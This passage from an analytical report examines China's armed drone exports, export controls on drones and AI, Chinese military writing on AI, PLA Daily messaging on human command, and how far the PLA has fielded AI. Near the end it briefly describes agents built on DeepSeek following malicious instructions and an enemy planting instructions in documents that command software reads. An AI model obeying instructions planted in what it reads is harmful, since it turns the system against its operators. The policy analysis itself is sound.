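The strike drones that China is known to export are much bigger than the Blowfish, and a crew on the ground watches the video, steers and decides when to fire. Most are medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) aircraft, which can stay up for many hours and carry missiles or guided bombs. Small drones have traditionally depended on a direct radio link, as IISS (2026) explains in another chapter of the same study, while the larger MALE types can use satellites to fly beyond the horizon.

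Two state-owned groups make the main drone models. China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation builds the CH, or "Rainbow", series, and the Aviation Industry Corporation of China builds the Wing Loong. CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, which uses SIPRI's register, counts 181 Chinese drones delivered to 13 countries between 2008 and 2018, of which 163 could carry out strikes. Based on the shares it gives, the UAE received about 40, Saudi Arabia 35, Egypt 28 and Pakistan 25.

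Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), updated in November 2026, covers the buyers up to the present. The table combines its entries with IISS figures for the Gulf.

| Buyer | Model | Number | Delivered or first seen | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Wing Loong I and II | 9+ and 3+ | 2015 and 2017 | Strikes in Yemen and Libya |
| Saudi Arabia | CH-4 and Wing Loong | Estimates differ | From 2015 | Several crashes in Yemen |
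| Iraq | CH-4 | 4 to 8 | 2015 | One still working in 2019 |
| Nigeria | CH-3A | Unknown | By 2015 | Regular strikes on Boko Haram since 2017 |
| Nigeria | Wing Loong II | 2 | 2020 | |
| Egypt | Wing Loong | Unknown | 2016 | Reported order for 10 WJ-70s in 2025 |
| Jordan | CH-4B | 6 | 2016 | Put up for sale |
| Kazakhstan | Wing Loong I | 2 | 2017 | May not be in use |
| Serbia | CH-92 | 6 | 2020 | |
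| Pakistan | CH-4 | 5 | 2021 | Based near the Indian border |
| Indonesia | CH-4 | 6 | 2021 | |
| Morocco | Wing Loong II | Unknown | 2022 | |
| Algeria | Wing Loong II | Unknown | 2023 | |
| DR Congo | CH-4 | 9 in the reported deal | From 2023 | Strikes on the M23 rebels |
| Iraq | CH-5 | Unknown | Seen in 2026 | |

The list is incomplete. *The Sky's the Limit* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, puts the number of buyers at about 18. The order figures are also rough. Drone Wars UK reports that Saudi Arabia ordered two CH-4s in 2014, while IISS lists at least 12. Governments seldom publish these deals, so researchers rely on satellite images, air shows and wreckage.

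Many customers were disappointed with their Chinese drones. IISS reports that Gulf states doubted the usefulness of their early models and did not want to depend on one supplier. Some of the older aircraft seem to have ended up in the wars in Libya and Sudan. Kania wrote in 2020 that the Rainbow's maker had opened factories in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia, but IISS found that the Saudi plant apparently never materialised.

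The sales earned China money, and Steve Tsang, a China specialist in London, told Ehret that exports should also let Chinese designers improve their drones after seeing them in real combat. Chinese media counted at least 260 Iraqi strikes with the CH-4 by 2018. The PLA has had no war of its own to provide such experience, so foreign buyers' results could be useful to it even when the aircraft perform badly.

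None of these deliveries shows China exporting weapons that choose their own targets. Newer types of weapon are harder to trace. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), which runs to September 2023, shows that sales of loitering munitions were accelerating. Software that can attack through jamming is more useful on these than on a MALE drone. But Drone Wars UK leaves one-way drones out of its list, and SIPRI's totals cover only major arms, so a swarm of small drones or command software could be sold without appearing in either. IISS lists no Chinese sale to a Gulf state after about 2023. The public record of 2025 and 2026 is therefore a poor guide to whether China is exporting the weapons that matter most to this argument.

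### How China compares with other sellers

China is no longer the leading exporter of armed drones. Kania still ranked it first for MALE drones in April 2020, but CNAS found that Chinese drone sales had peaked in 2014 and that Turkey had overtaken China by 2021. Turkey, China and the United States had made 69 sales of armed drones since 2018, 65 percent of them by Turkey, 26 percent by China and 8 percent by the United States. Turkey has since extended its lead. According to Drone Wars UK, 24 countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the beginning of 2021.

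In *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (2025), by Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, the Norwegian researcher Pinar Tank gives the 65 percent figure as Turkey's share of the whole military drone market. But the CNAS calculation behind that figure covers only armed drones from three suppliers and excludes Israel, which, according to JNS, leads the world in sales of loitering munitions.

China sold armed drones to countries that could not buy them from the United States. Washington applied the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among suppliers to restrain exports of missiles and large drones, so strictly that even Jordan, a close ally, could not buy armed American drones. Israel, which never signed the agreement, sold Heron and Hermes drones on four continents. The Trump administration loosened the American rules in 2018, citing Chinese competition, and again in 2020. In May 2025 Qatar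 agreed to buy eight American MQ-9Bs for almost $2 billion, and IISS reports that Saudi Arabia was negotiating a package that could include up to 200 drones.

Turkey also sells drones to governments that use them carelessly. Tank describes its export conditions as lax, and International Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024) warns that its sales could escalate conflicts. Human Rights Watch documented heavy civilian casualties from Burkina Faso's Turkish drones. The Congolese army apparently killed a French aid worker in a strike on Goma in March 2026, and the only armed drones that Drone Wars UK lists for it are Chinese. China is a middling arms exporter overall. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) puts its share of world exports in 2021–25 at 5.6 percent, against 42 percent for the United States. Pakistan received 61 percent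 of China's arms exports.

Other countries also sell or offer systems with more autonomy than China is known to have delivered. Israel's Harpy, which IISS traces to a German design, searches for radar signals and dives on their source. It is similar to the radar-hunting drone that China's proposed ban would not cover. Its makers later developed the Harop, a version with cameras and a data link that let an operator take part. The Israeli company Axon Vision has contracts to supply a maker of loitering munitions with software that recognises targets automatically. The American company Shield AI markets AI-powered drones, and Middle East Eye reports that Saudi Arabia has been in talks to buy them. Saudi Arabia may therefore buy from an American company the kind of product that Allen worried it would buy from Ziyan.

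### How Beijing defends its sales

China officially answers criticism of its arms sales by citing three principles in its export regulations, which date from 1997. A sale should serve the buyer's legitimate self-defence, should not harm regional or world peace, and should not interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. In 2020 China also joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which forbids governments to sell arms they know will be used to attack civilians. The United States, Israel and Turkey had signed the treaty by then but not ratified it.

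The principles are hard to apply to many of these sales. Saudi Arabia and the UAE flew Chinese drones over Yemen, and Beijing could call this self-defence only by accepting the buyers' view of the war. The rule against interference also gives China a reason not to ask what Nigeria or Ethiopia does with drones at home. American law requires more scrutiny of buyers' human rights records, but the amount of American equipment in the Yemen war suggests that this scrutiny often made little difference.

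Beijing's stronger argument is that these are ordinary weapons under human command. Its diplomats have asked for a ban on weapons that nobody controls, and a crew in a ground station controls the Wing Loong. Exporting remotely piloted drones is consistent with that position, however narrowly China defines autonomous weapons. Exporting a weapon like the one Ziyan advertised would be harder to reconcile with Chinese officials' calls for human control, if it worked as advertised.

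### Controls on drones and AI

China has also restricted exports. In July 2023 its commerce ministry announced that companies would need licences to export certain long-range civilian drones, drone engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment. It also barred exporters from selling other civilian drones if they knew the buyer would use them for military purposes. The ministry presented the rules as a way to keep civilian products out of wars. Both armies in Ukraine were flying Chinese quadcopters at the time.

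China's later conduct looks more like leverage. RUSI (2025), a London defence think tank, reports that in December 2024 China held back batteries from Skydio, an American drone maker, and that it has directed production to Russia and away from Ukraine. China has also limited or closely examined Ukraine's purchases of the permanent magnets used in drone motors. RUSI wants to warn Western governments against relying on Chinese parts, so it had reason to emphasise these cases, but a government acting mainly out of caution about weapons would have treated both armies alike.

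On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover companies that install restricted models on computers abroad, but not foreigners who use them through a website or app. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public and offer simpler licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

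The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Part of the draft fits that aim, because a Chinese company can cut off a dangerous customer who uses its model through an app but cannot recall a copy running on a foreign server. The more lenient treatment of open-source models fits less well, because anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards. The draft makes more sense as an attempt to keep the most valuable know-how in China while letting Chinese models spread. It would also give Beijing a licensing power that it could use against Washington, much as it has used magnets. The draft may still change, and the ministry may want both safety and leverage.

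These controls reveal little about autonomous weapons, because the drone rules cover civilian and dual-use goods and the AI draft covers technology. Beijing could act more directly through the licences it already requires for arms sales, by announcing that no Chinese company may export a weapon that attacks without a person approving the target. Chinese arms makers would lose some business, and foreign buyers and intelligence services could check whether the companies complied.

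## What Chinese officers and military scholars write

Analysts can see what Chinese institutions do from tenders and arms sales, but they have to infer why. Chinese officers, engineers and military scholars discuss the reasons in journals that few foreigners read. Most hope AI will help the PLA catch up with American forces. Many also doubt that the technology is reliable and fear that it will make crises between nuclear powers more dangerous, but few conclude that China should slow down.

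### Why analysts read military journals

Meng Xiangqing had reason to sound cautious in Singapore because he was speaking to foreign officials. Engineers who write in Chinese for the journal *National Defense Technology* have little to gain by misleading their readers, who may build or operate the same equipment. For this reason, Bresnick (2024), in the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, thought it unlikely that such authors misrepresent the technology on purpose. CSET had also used journals for an earlier study, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), partly because official plans are a poor guide to what engineers achieve in practice.

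Journals also have weaknesses as evidence. Authors outside the PLA do not see its secret programmes, and officers who do cannot write about them. Censors can remove articles. Criticizing the PLA can damage a career, so authors often write that China should develop a capability when they mean that it lacks one. Bresnick reasonably counted such recommendations as evidence of shortcomings, but some of the admissions he reported are therefore his own inferences. Authors may also exaggerate shortcomings, because an engineer can use a warning that China has fallen behind to argue for a bigger budget.

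### What they hope for and what they fear

For a 2020 study, CSET reviewed 58 articles published from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities. These writers were optimistic that AI would make it easier to find, track and strike targets. They expected the gains to come mainly from smarter munitions, drones and software that sorts intelligence. They also thought AI would make it cheaper to deploy forces or to send an opponent a warning.

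One technical fear was that an enemy could feed a system "adversarial examples", inputs altered to fool it, such as a pattern painted on a truck that makes the software classify it as a bus. Another was that hackers could reach the networks commanders use to give orders.

The authors were also concerned about strategic stability, the condition in which neither of two nuclear powers has a reason to strike first. They most often argued that AI could cause miscalculation or escalation and weaken a country's ability to retaliate. If American software could find China's missiles or break into its command networks, Chinese leaders would have less time to decide whether an attack had begun and more reason to fire before they lost the chance. The authors worried about particular American projects, including the AI-enabled AGM-158C anti-ship missile and software that automatically finds and exploits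 security holes.

CSET found that the Chinese authors tended to overestimate American military AI, at times because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared this to the Cold War "missile gap", when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Such misperceptions can drive an arms race even if neither side is far ahead. American officials and commentators have warned for years that China is winning in AI, while Chinese authors were telling their colleagues that it was losing.

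Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, found the same preoccupation in a larger collection of 140 Chinese articles, published between 1988 and 2022, whose titles contained the words for both "intelligent" and "military". Ninety of them mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined. Chinese authors showed little interest in the subject until 2015. Their interest grew quickly after the Pentagon announced the Third Offset and, in 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players.

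The most cited of the 140 articles drew military lessons from AlphaGo. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University, who co-wrote it, argued elsewhere that intelligentization differs from the earlier stages of modernization. In his account, a military late to mechanize can buy new equipment, and one late to build networks can catch up gradually. With AI, he wrote, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war may come first.

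Zeng found few dissenters. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI's prospects could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but nearly all the other authors urged China to hurry. The selection probably exaggerates the enthusiasm, since people who put AI and the military in a title tend to favor combining them.

### Why they do not trust the machines

To find doubts about military AI, Bresnick searched a Chinese academic database for articles from 2020 to 2022. He read the 130 that dealt with military AI and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles to it. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, researchers in the arms industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory described China's military AI as "still in its infancy"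 compared with that of other powers, though Bresnick thought this might be an overstatement.

Many authors worried that nobody can explain how machine learning systems reach their conclusions. A commander who doesn't know why the software recommends an attack may ignore good advice, or may come to accept whatever it proposes, which is known as automation bias. Some authors wrote that AI cannot make value judgements or tell combatants from non-combatants. Chinese diplomats raised a similar doubt at the UN in 2024. They probably did not invent it for foreigners, since Chinese specialists had already raised it among themselves.

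One article warned against using unexplainable algorithms in nuclear command or early warning. Early warning is one of the functions the Lima statement leaves out. But some Chinese experts also see opportunities to use AI in nuclear command, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

**Data.** China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so the PLA has little combat data to train software on. Its exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles. If the opposing side in an exercise always attacks at dawn along the same road, a model trained on the records will predict the same attack in a real battle. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the navy still kept some data on paper and seldom digitized it, which introduced errors and prevented other units from using the data. They suggested training models on small samples, generating artificial data and hiring commercial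 data-processing firms.

**Testing.** The officers and scholars agreed that tests are essential to trust, but no army can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Tests are expensive and can be dangerous, and the PLA lacked common standards for them. Several writers wanted manufacturers to test each component and then the whole combination, because a drone that flies well alone may still fail in a swarm.

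**Networks.** An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its ground station. Satellite links can be slow, and underwater vehicles can barely communicate over long distances. Some authors wanted better networks, including 5G and links that reorganize themselves when a drone is lost. Others wanted more autonomy, so that vehicles would depend less on their links.

Doubts about reliability can lead officers to favour autonomy over human control. An officer may conclude that a drone's weak point is its link to the operator, and that it should therefore finish the mission alone. That would conflict with China's 2022 proposal that people should be able to suspend an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time.

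### Fear of failure and fear of a race

Chinese officers can have misgivings about military AI without worrying about an arms race. An officer who worries only about mistakes has reason to improve the technology, and would want the PLA to buy software that found mobile missile launchers without error. The same software would further alarm an officer who fears for China's nuclear deterrent, because the Americans could build it too. That officer has reason to limit such weapons, at least if the Americans accept the same limits.

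Bresnick devoted about 15 pages to technical obstacles and only a short passage to strategic stability. There he reported that most of the authors he cited thought emerging technologies could harm stability, making pre-emptive strikes and arms races more likely and escalation harder to control. He did not say how many of them discussed arms races.

These proportions do not show which worry is more common. Bresnick set out to study obstacles, so he naturally wrote mostly about them. But six of his seven pairs of search terms combined AI or machine learning with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", which would have favored authors who already worried about war between great powers. None of the studies counted both kinds of doubt in a neutral sample, so they do not establish that Chinese officers care about reliability and not about a race.

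The Chinese writers in these studies who feared a race seldom called for restraint. Those Bresnick studied called AI a "double-edged sword" but still appeared to favour developing it, because they thought it gave the PLA its best chance of winning a future war. Those in the 2020 review often cited the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up research. The wary state in the payoff table would reason the same way, because it fears a race but fears falling behind more. Officers of an ambitious state would also complain of being behind, but they would have less reason to dwell on nuclear instability in articles meant for colleagues. The journals are therefore modest evidence that the worry is sincere, and stronger evidence that it does not slow the PLA down. CSET acknowledged that nobody knows whether China would hold back if the United States did.

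### What the PLA's newspaper tells its readers

The *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, addresses the whole force, whereas journals carry arguments among specialists. Lim searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles, published from January 2018 to June 2026, and selected about 57,000 on AI, command or Party control. An article counted as affirming human authority if it gave a commander the final decision or responsibility, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Lim identified these articles by combinations of keywords rather than classifying them by hand, so the figures measure how often certain wording appears.

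| Articles in the *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| On AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Affirming the human commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |
| Linking AI to the quality or management of data | 9 | 77 | 8.6-fold |

Lim emphasizes the 3.4-fold increase in articles affirming human authority, but most of it came from the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. If the share of such articles had stayed at its 2018 level, there would have been about 117 in 2025. There were 153, so only about 36 of the 108 additional articles reflect greater emphasis. Articles linking AI to command, which are the most likely to raise the question of human authority, roughly tripled over the same period, so affirmations hardly became more frequent relative to them.

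The figures better support Lim's more modest point, that enthusiasm for AI has not crowded out the message. If editors had wanted to prepare officers for command by machine, they could have dropped it, but they printed it more often. About 94 percent of the AI articles in 2025 did not contain it, though many of those were presumably about subjects such as maintenance or training, where there is no need to say who decides.

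Lim treats the repeated message as evidence of the institution's commitment, not of its sincerity. Dahm, a retired American naval intelligence officer, gave single articles less weight. *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm, 2020) describes them as contributions to a lively debate that have the military's tacit endorsement but are far from official guidance. On that view, one article affirming human authority would prove little, but eight years of repetition make the position hard to dismiss as one faction's opinion.

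The commitment's requirements are less clear. In the newspaper's account, commanders may delegate limited autonomy to machines as long as they keep the power to intervene. Dahm found that the PLA also believes its planners can build command into equipment and campaign plans before the fighting starts. A general who approved such a plan could claim to have made the decision, even if the weapons later acted without contact with anyone.

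Dahm cites two companion articles from January 2020. One argues that people remain central to war. The other predicts "autonomous swarm attrition warfare" and "autonomous dormant assault warfare", in which machines wait near important targets until something activates them. The two positions are compatible if human control means that a person planned the attack.

Articles in the newspaper defend human command mainly on the grounds that only a person can bear responsibility for a war. Lim found that they justified it in operational terms, such as the commander and the battlefield, more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. This weakens the idea that "human control" simply means Party control. Lim warns against reading too much into the count, because professional duty and loyalty to the Party are not separate in the PLA. Officers also protect their own standing when they write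 that no algorithm can replace them. None of these motives has much to do with arms races, since a force can keep its commanders in charge and still build AI weapons as fast as it can.

### The purges and the turn to AI

Xi was removing experienced commanders while the newspaper was praising them. According to Small Wars Journal, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and 101 people including suspected cases. In August 2026 Lim reported that the post of chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

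Lim argues that Xi's distrust of his commanders explains both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI, because he hopes that machines will make up for the commanders he removes. Probasco and colleagues had already linked the PLA's tenders for decision support to its doubts about its officers. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul went further in *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), writing that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and that the PLA might be tempted to use such software in place of inexperienced officers.

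Lim found almost no support for that idea in the *PLA Daily*, where authors consistently describe AI as an assistant. But both accounts could be correct, because a weak officer who accepts every proposal from the software still formally has final authority. CSET's argument is least certain about the leaders' motives, since a tender describes a product and seldom shows whom the buyer distrusts. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick also doubts that the PLA's centralized decision-making would let it use these systems well.

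The timing weakens a simple version of Lim's argument. Hu and his colleagues were recommending AI for military decisions in 2016, years before the present round of purges began in about 2023. The purges may have made AI more attractive to Xi, but they did not start the PLA's interest in it. They also do not necessarily reflect doubt about the generals' competence. An author in China Leadership Monitor examined officers' biographies and concluded that most of the purges were meant to clean up corrupt parts of the PLA and prepare it for combat by 2027, although they had probably set that preparation back.

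Concerns about loyalty may also link AI to the purges. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, raises the possibility that PLA leaders could turn to AI command systems to overcome disloyalty if corruption persists among senior officers. A leader who wanted AI because software does not take bribes or join factions would care about controlling the army, and hardly at all about whether other countries were arming in response.

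### False reports and the data AI needs

Lim doubts that machines can compensate for Xi's officers, even if Xi wants them to, because the machines depend on what the officers report. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) had warned a year earlier that subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. Lim adds the effect of the purges. A brigade commander who has watched his superiors disappear might report that 90 percent of his vehicles are ready for combat when only 60 percent are. A planning system that used the report would recommend an operation that needs the vehicles that are not ready. The general who received the plan might trust it more than a subordinate's word, because it has exact figures and appears objective.

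The PLA's leaders know that some units submit false reports. Lim cites disciplinary rules from late 2025 in which the Central Military Commission warned units not to fake their readiness for war or invent training results. The term "data fabrication" appeared in six *PLA Daily* articles in all of 2025 and in 24 in the first half of 2026. *PLA Daily* articles also often describe how poor data spoils AI, for instance by making a model fire at less important targets. Yet in several searches, Lim found no article saying that frightened officers could corrupt the data on which military AI depends.

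Lim offers two explanations for this silence. Editors may refuse to print the connection because it would blame Xi's own campaign, or officers may not have noticed it. Lim does not claim to know which is right, but argues that an army cannot deal with a problem it cannot discuss in its own press. That goes too far, because the PLA can discuss the problem in classified meetings and reports. The data also had faults before the current purges. The Chinese writers Bresnick cites were complaining about paper records and unrealistic exercises between 2020 and 2022. Lim's argument that false reports are now degrading the PLA's AI is a plausible inference, but Lim identifies no system that has failed for this reason.

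Lim acknowledges that the problem would not affect all military AI equally. Software that advises a general on whether his forces are ready depends on reports from people who may be afraid to tell the truth, while software that finds ships in satellite images or submarines in sonar recordings is trained mostly on sensor data. False reporting would therefore do the least damage to the PLA's targeting systems, which its opponents have most reason to fear.

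## What has been fielded, and how it compares with the United States

Targeting software threatens China's opponents only once PLA units have it, and outsiders find it hard to check whether they do. Analysts can count tanks in satellite photographs, but a drone that chooses its own route looks the same from above as one flown by a pilot on the ground. Analysts therefore have to rely on parades, accounts of exercises and a few operations near Taiwan.

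### Displayed, tested or deployed

The PLA displayed its newest unmanned equipment at the Victory Day parade in Beijing in September 2025. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul open *China's AI Arsenal* with the parade, noting ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and uncrewed jets meant to fly beside piloted ones. Parades are weak evidence of capability. Spectators could see the aircraft but not whether their software could keep them beside a piloted jet in a hard turn. The PLA also chose what to show, and an army that wants to deter the United States has a reason to display weapons before they are ready.

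In the table, "deployed" means that the PLA uses the system outside trials, and "tested" includes use in exercises.

| System | What the AI would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, drones and uncrewed jets in the Beijing parade | Steer, and in some cases work with crewed units | Displayed, 2025 |
| Atlas drone swarm | Coordinate many small drones | Displayed, 2026 |
| Jiutian, a large drone that launches smaller ones | Coordinate the smaller drones | Displayed, 2026 |
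| FH-97A uncrewed jet | Fly in a team with a piloted aircraft | In development, early 2024 |
| Long-range artillery | Help with aiming | Tested, 2023 |
| Target recognition and fire allocation | Identify targets and match weapons to them | Tested, 2026 |
| Command decision support | Propose options to a commander | Tested, 2026 |
| Virtual battlefields | Simulate combat and imitate an opponent | Deployed for training |
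| Surveillance satellites | Detect and follow objects automatically | Partly deployed, 2024 |
| WZ-7 surveillance drone | Nothing known | Deployed near Taiwan |

The entries for 2026 come from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, which the Syrian news agency SANA summarized. Fire allocation means deciding which weapon goes to which target, such as sending two missiles at a radar and none at a decoy. Most of the public tenders that CSET read concerned earlier steps, such as finding and tracking targets, so these exercises took AI closer to the attack. But officers using such software in an exercise may make every decision or hardly any.

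The WZ-7 is the clearest case of real use. On 17 January 2026, one of these drones flew for four minutes over Pratas, an island in the South China Sea that Taiwan controls. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) quotes a description of the flight as possibly the first confirmed PLA violation of Taiwan's territorial airspace in decades. In the same weeks, the PLA ran a transponder-spoofing operation, in which an aircraft broadcasts a false identity. Analysts regarded these operations as rehearsals for a conflict. Neither requires AI, since a WZ-7 can follow a flight plan and a transponder can be set to send a false identity.

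Satellite surveillance is a better candidate for a task in which the PLA already relies on AI. The Department of War counted more than 359 Chinese surveillance satellites in January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018. It listed automatic detection and tracking from low orbit among the technologies that the PLA was "investing in and fielding". A fleet of that size probably takes more pictures than people can examine, which gives the PLA a reason to automate the work.

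Sources disagree about how much the PLA uses AI in training. Bresnick and colleagues write that officers and soldiers already use it to simulate battlefields and model an opponent's behaviour. The Department of War, describing 2024, said only that the PLA was "almost certainly" working to add more AI to its war games. The PLA may have made progress between the two accounts, or Bresnick and colleagues may have treated tenders as evidence of use.

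A November 2026 report by two U.S. House committees has the same problem. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA is "actively using" models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training, but the procurement records the article describes are requests for servers that can run those models. The committees also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of the AI company Zhipu, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed.

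### How analysts have judged the PLA's progress

In 2023, "seemingly most Chinese and many foreign analysts" thought the PLA was far from any revolutionary use of AI, according to John Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve*. The PLA was still struggling with the reforms and basic skills needed to use AI in its current operations.

Jacob Stokes of CNAS reached a similar conclusion in his February 2024 testimony to the U.S.-China Commission, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*. He called the public information on fielded systems "sparse". The PLA had plenty of lethal weapons, but none appeared to have meaningful autonomy based on AI. Stokes thought the PLA probably already used simple AI to sort intelligence and would soon use it for maintenance, where it could borrow from the commercial sector.

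Stokes expected the PLA to bring AI into command in three stages. It would begin with cyber tools for disrupting an enemy's communications, then adopt software that controls drones and plans battles, and only much later consider AI for strategic decisions. He thought Chinese leaders would hesitate over the last stage because the technology was immature and they insist on political control, especially of nuclear weapons. The exercises of 2026 belong to the middle stage, so the PLA seems to have moved roughly as he expected.

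He also saw bureaucratic obstacles. The Strategic Support Force, which ran space and cyber warfare, appeared to control most of the PLA's resources for AI. Two months after Stokes testified, Beijing dissolved it and divided its work among three new or reorganized forces. The change may help in the long run, but it shows that the PLA was still deciding who should run these programmes.

The Department of War's latest report, from December 2025, covers 2024. It found that the PLA was still writing its theory and doctrine for intelligentized war and experimenting with AI tools, while AI and unmanned systems appeared increasingly often in exercises. Meia Nouwens, writing for NBR in October 2025, thought outsiders could not accurately measure how far the PLA had built AI into its forces. According to Euronews' *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026), experts still considered the extent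 of this integration unclear in June 2026, despite displays of autonomous drones and robot dogs.

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul are more impressed. They acknowledge that Chinese state media may oversell new weapons, but conclude from the tenders that "the PLA is delivering". Their first example is drone swarms that the PLA "is developing", which is not evidence of delivery, and their study of the tenders a month earlier had not shown that any of the requested systems worked. The essay is more convincing about the obstacles. Soldiers must learn to operate large numbers of drones without destroying their own side's. Developers also need data that isn't available online, such as classified images of foreign equipment and the signals particular radars emit.

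Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, thinks analysts pay too much attention to who is ahead. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) examined models from China's seven leading AI developers and argued that analysts should judge them by what they can do, regardless of how they compare with American ones. If a Chinese model can break into a power company's network, the company is in danger even if an American model could do it faster. He found that Chinese models could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. He also wrote that "practical friction" slows the PLA's adoption of civilian AI, but that no Chinese company has the legal or political room to refuse the Party.

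Remler also cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. He presents this as a danger to foreign users. It would be just as dangerous for a PLA unit that used DeepSeek in its command software, because an enemy could plant instructions in the documents the software reads.

In *Peace Disease* (CSIS, November 2026), Jones, Heginbotham and Byman warned against inferring military effectiveness from equipment. They interviewed military operators from countries including the United States, Japan, India and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly. They concluded that the PLA could have serious trouble with "dynamic targeting", or striking targets that nobody planned for, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel and leaves ten minutes later. They called submarine and anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles'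 heel". They also listed falsified training certificates among the effects of corruption, which is a reason to be careful with the PLA's accounts of its own exercises.

Jones and colleagues looked for weaknesses to balance a literature that mostly describes strengths. But the weaknesses they found match what the PLA has been trying to buy. Tenders for submarine detection and fast targeting may therefore be better evidence of capabilities the PLA lacks than of ones it has.

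### Whether it is a race

Fast growth on both sides does not by itself make an arms race. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who modelled arms races in the 1930s, separated reaction to a rival from the other causes of growth. For a state with arms *x* and a rival with arms *y*, he wrote, in effect:

change in *x* per year = *k·y* − *a·x* + *g*

Here *k* measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival's arms, and *a* measures how much the cost of its own arms holds it back. The last term, *g*, stands for ambitions and grievances that would lead it to arm even against an unarmed rival. Suppose the PLA orders 1,000 attack drones a year, 900 for its plans against Taiwan and 100 because the Pentagon is buying drones. China would be reacting to the United States, but ending the American programme would remove only a tenth of the orders.

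**The case for reaction.** Bresnick and colleagues found PLA requests that "looked strikingly similar" to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's project to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services through AI and computer networks. They also compared the PLA's requests for large numbers of small, cheap drones to Replicator, a Pentagon plan to acquire thousands of expendable ones. They wrote that Chinese ideas "resemble" American programmes, not that China copied them, and that some of the similarities "seem poised" to lock the two countries into a cycle. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes that cycle as already under way, with each country driving the other to escalate.

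Chinese programmes may resemble American ones for reasons other than imitation. The Pentagon announced Replicator in 2023, but the Chinese air force was already publicizing a contest for autonomous drone swarms in 2018. The war in Ukraine also showed armies the value of cheap drones, and the Department of War reports that the PLA has moved quickly to apply its lessons about autonomous systems. China and the United States could therefore be placing similar orders without copying each other. A tender that cited an American programme as its model, or a surge of orders soon after an American announcement, would be better evidence that China was reacting to the United States.

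The US Department of War describes the PLA's latest strategic guidelines as "focused squarely on the United States", although the guidelines are secret and the department has to infer their content from other military writings. PLA researchers have argued that the guidelines should respond to the Pentagon's 2022 National Defense Strategy. The PLA also trains against "blue forces", units that imitate American equipment and tactics.

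The tenders for countering submarines and satellites are also reactions, because they target American strengths. According to Bresnick and colleagues, China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space and hopes eventually to follow American submarines around the world. It is also pursuing small robots that could latch onto a satellite and disable it. But American submarines and satellites worried China long before AI did, and China would have reason to use AI against them even if the Pentagon had none.

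A race would also require Washington to react, and there is plenty of evidence that it does. Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States and its allies build cheap unmanned underwater vehicles faster, to exploit China's weakness under the sea. If Washington does so, the PLA will need better software to find them, and each side will be reacting to the other.

American reactions can also rest on bad numbers. In early December 2026 President Trump urged Congress to approve $1.5 trillion in military spending, writing that China was spending "over 4 Trillion Dollars, including Subsidies", according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. SIPRI's estimate for China in 2025 was $336 billion, about a twelfth of Trump's figure.

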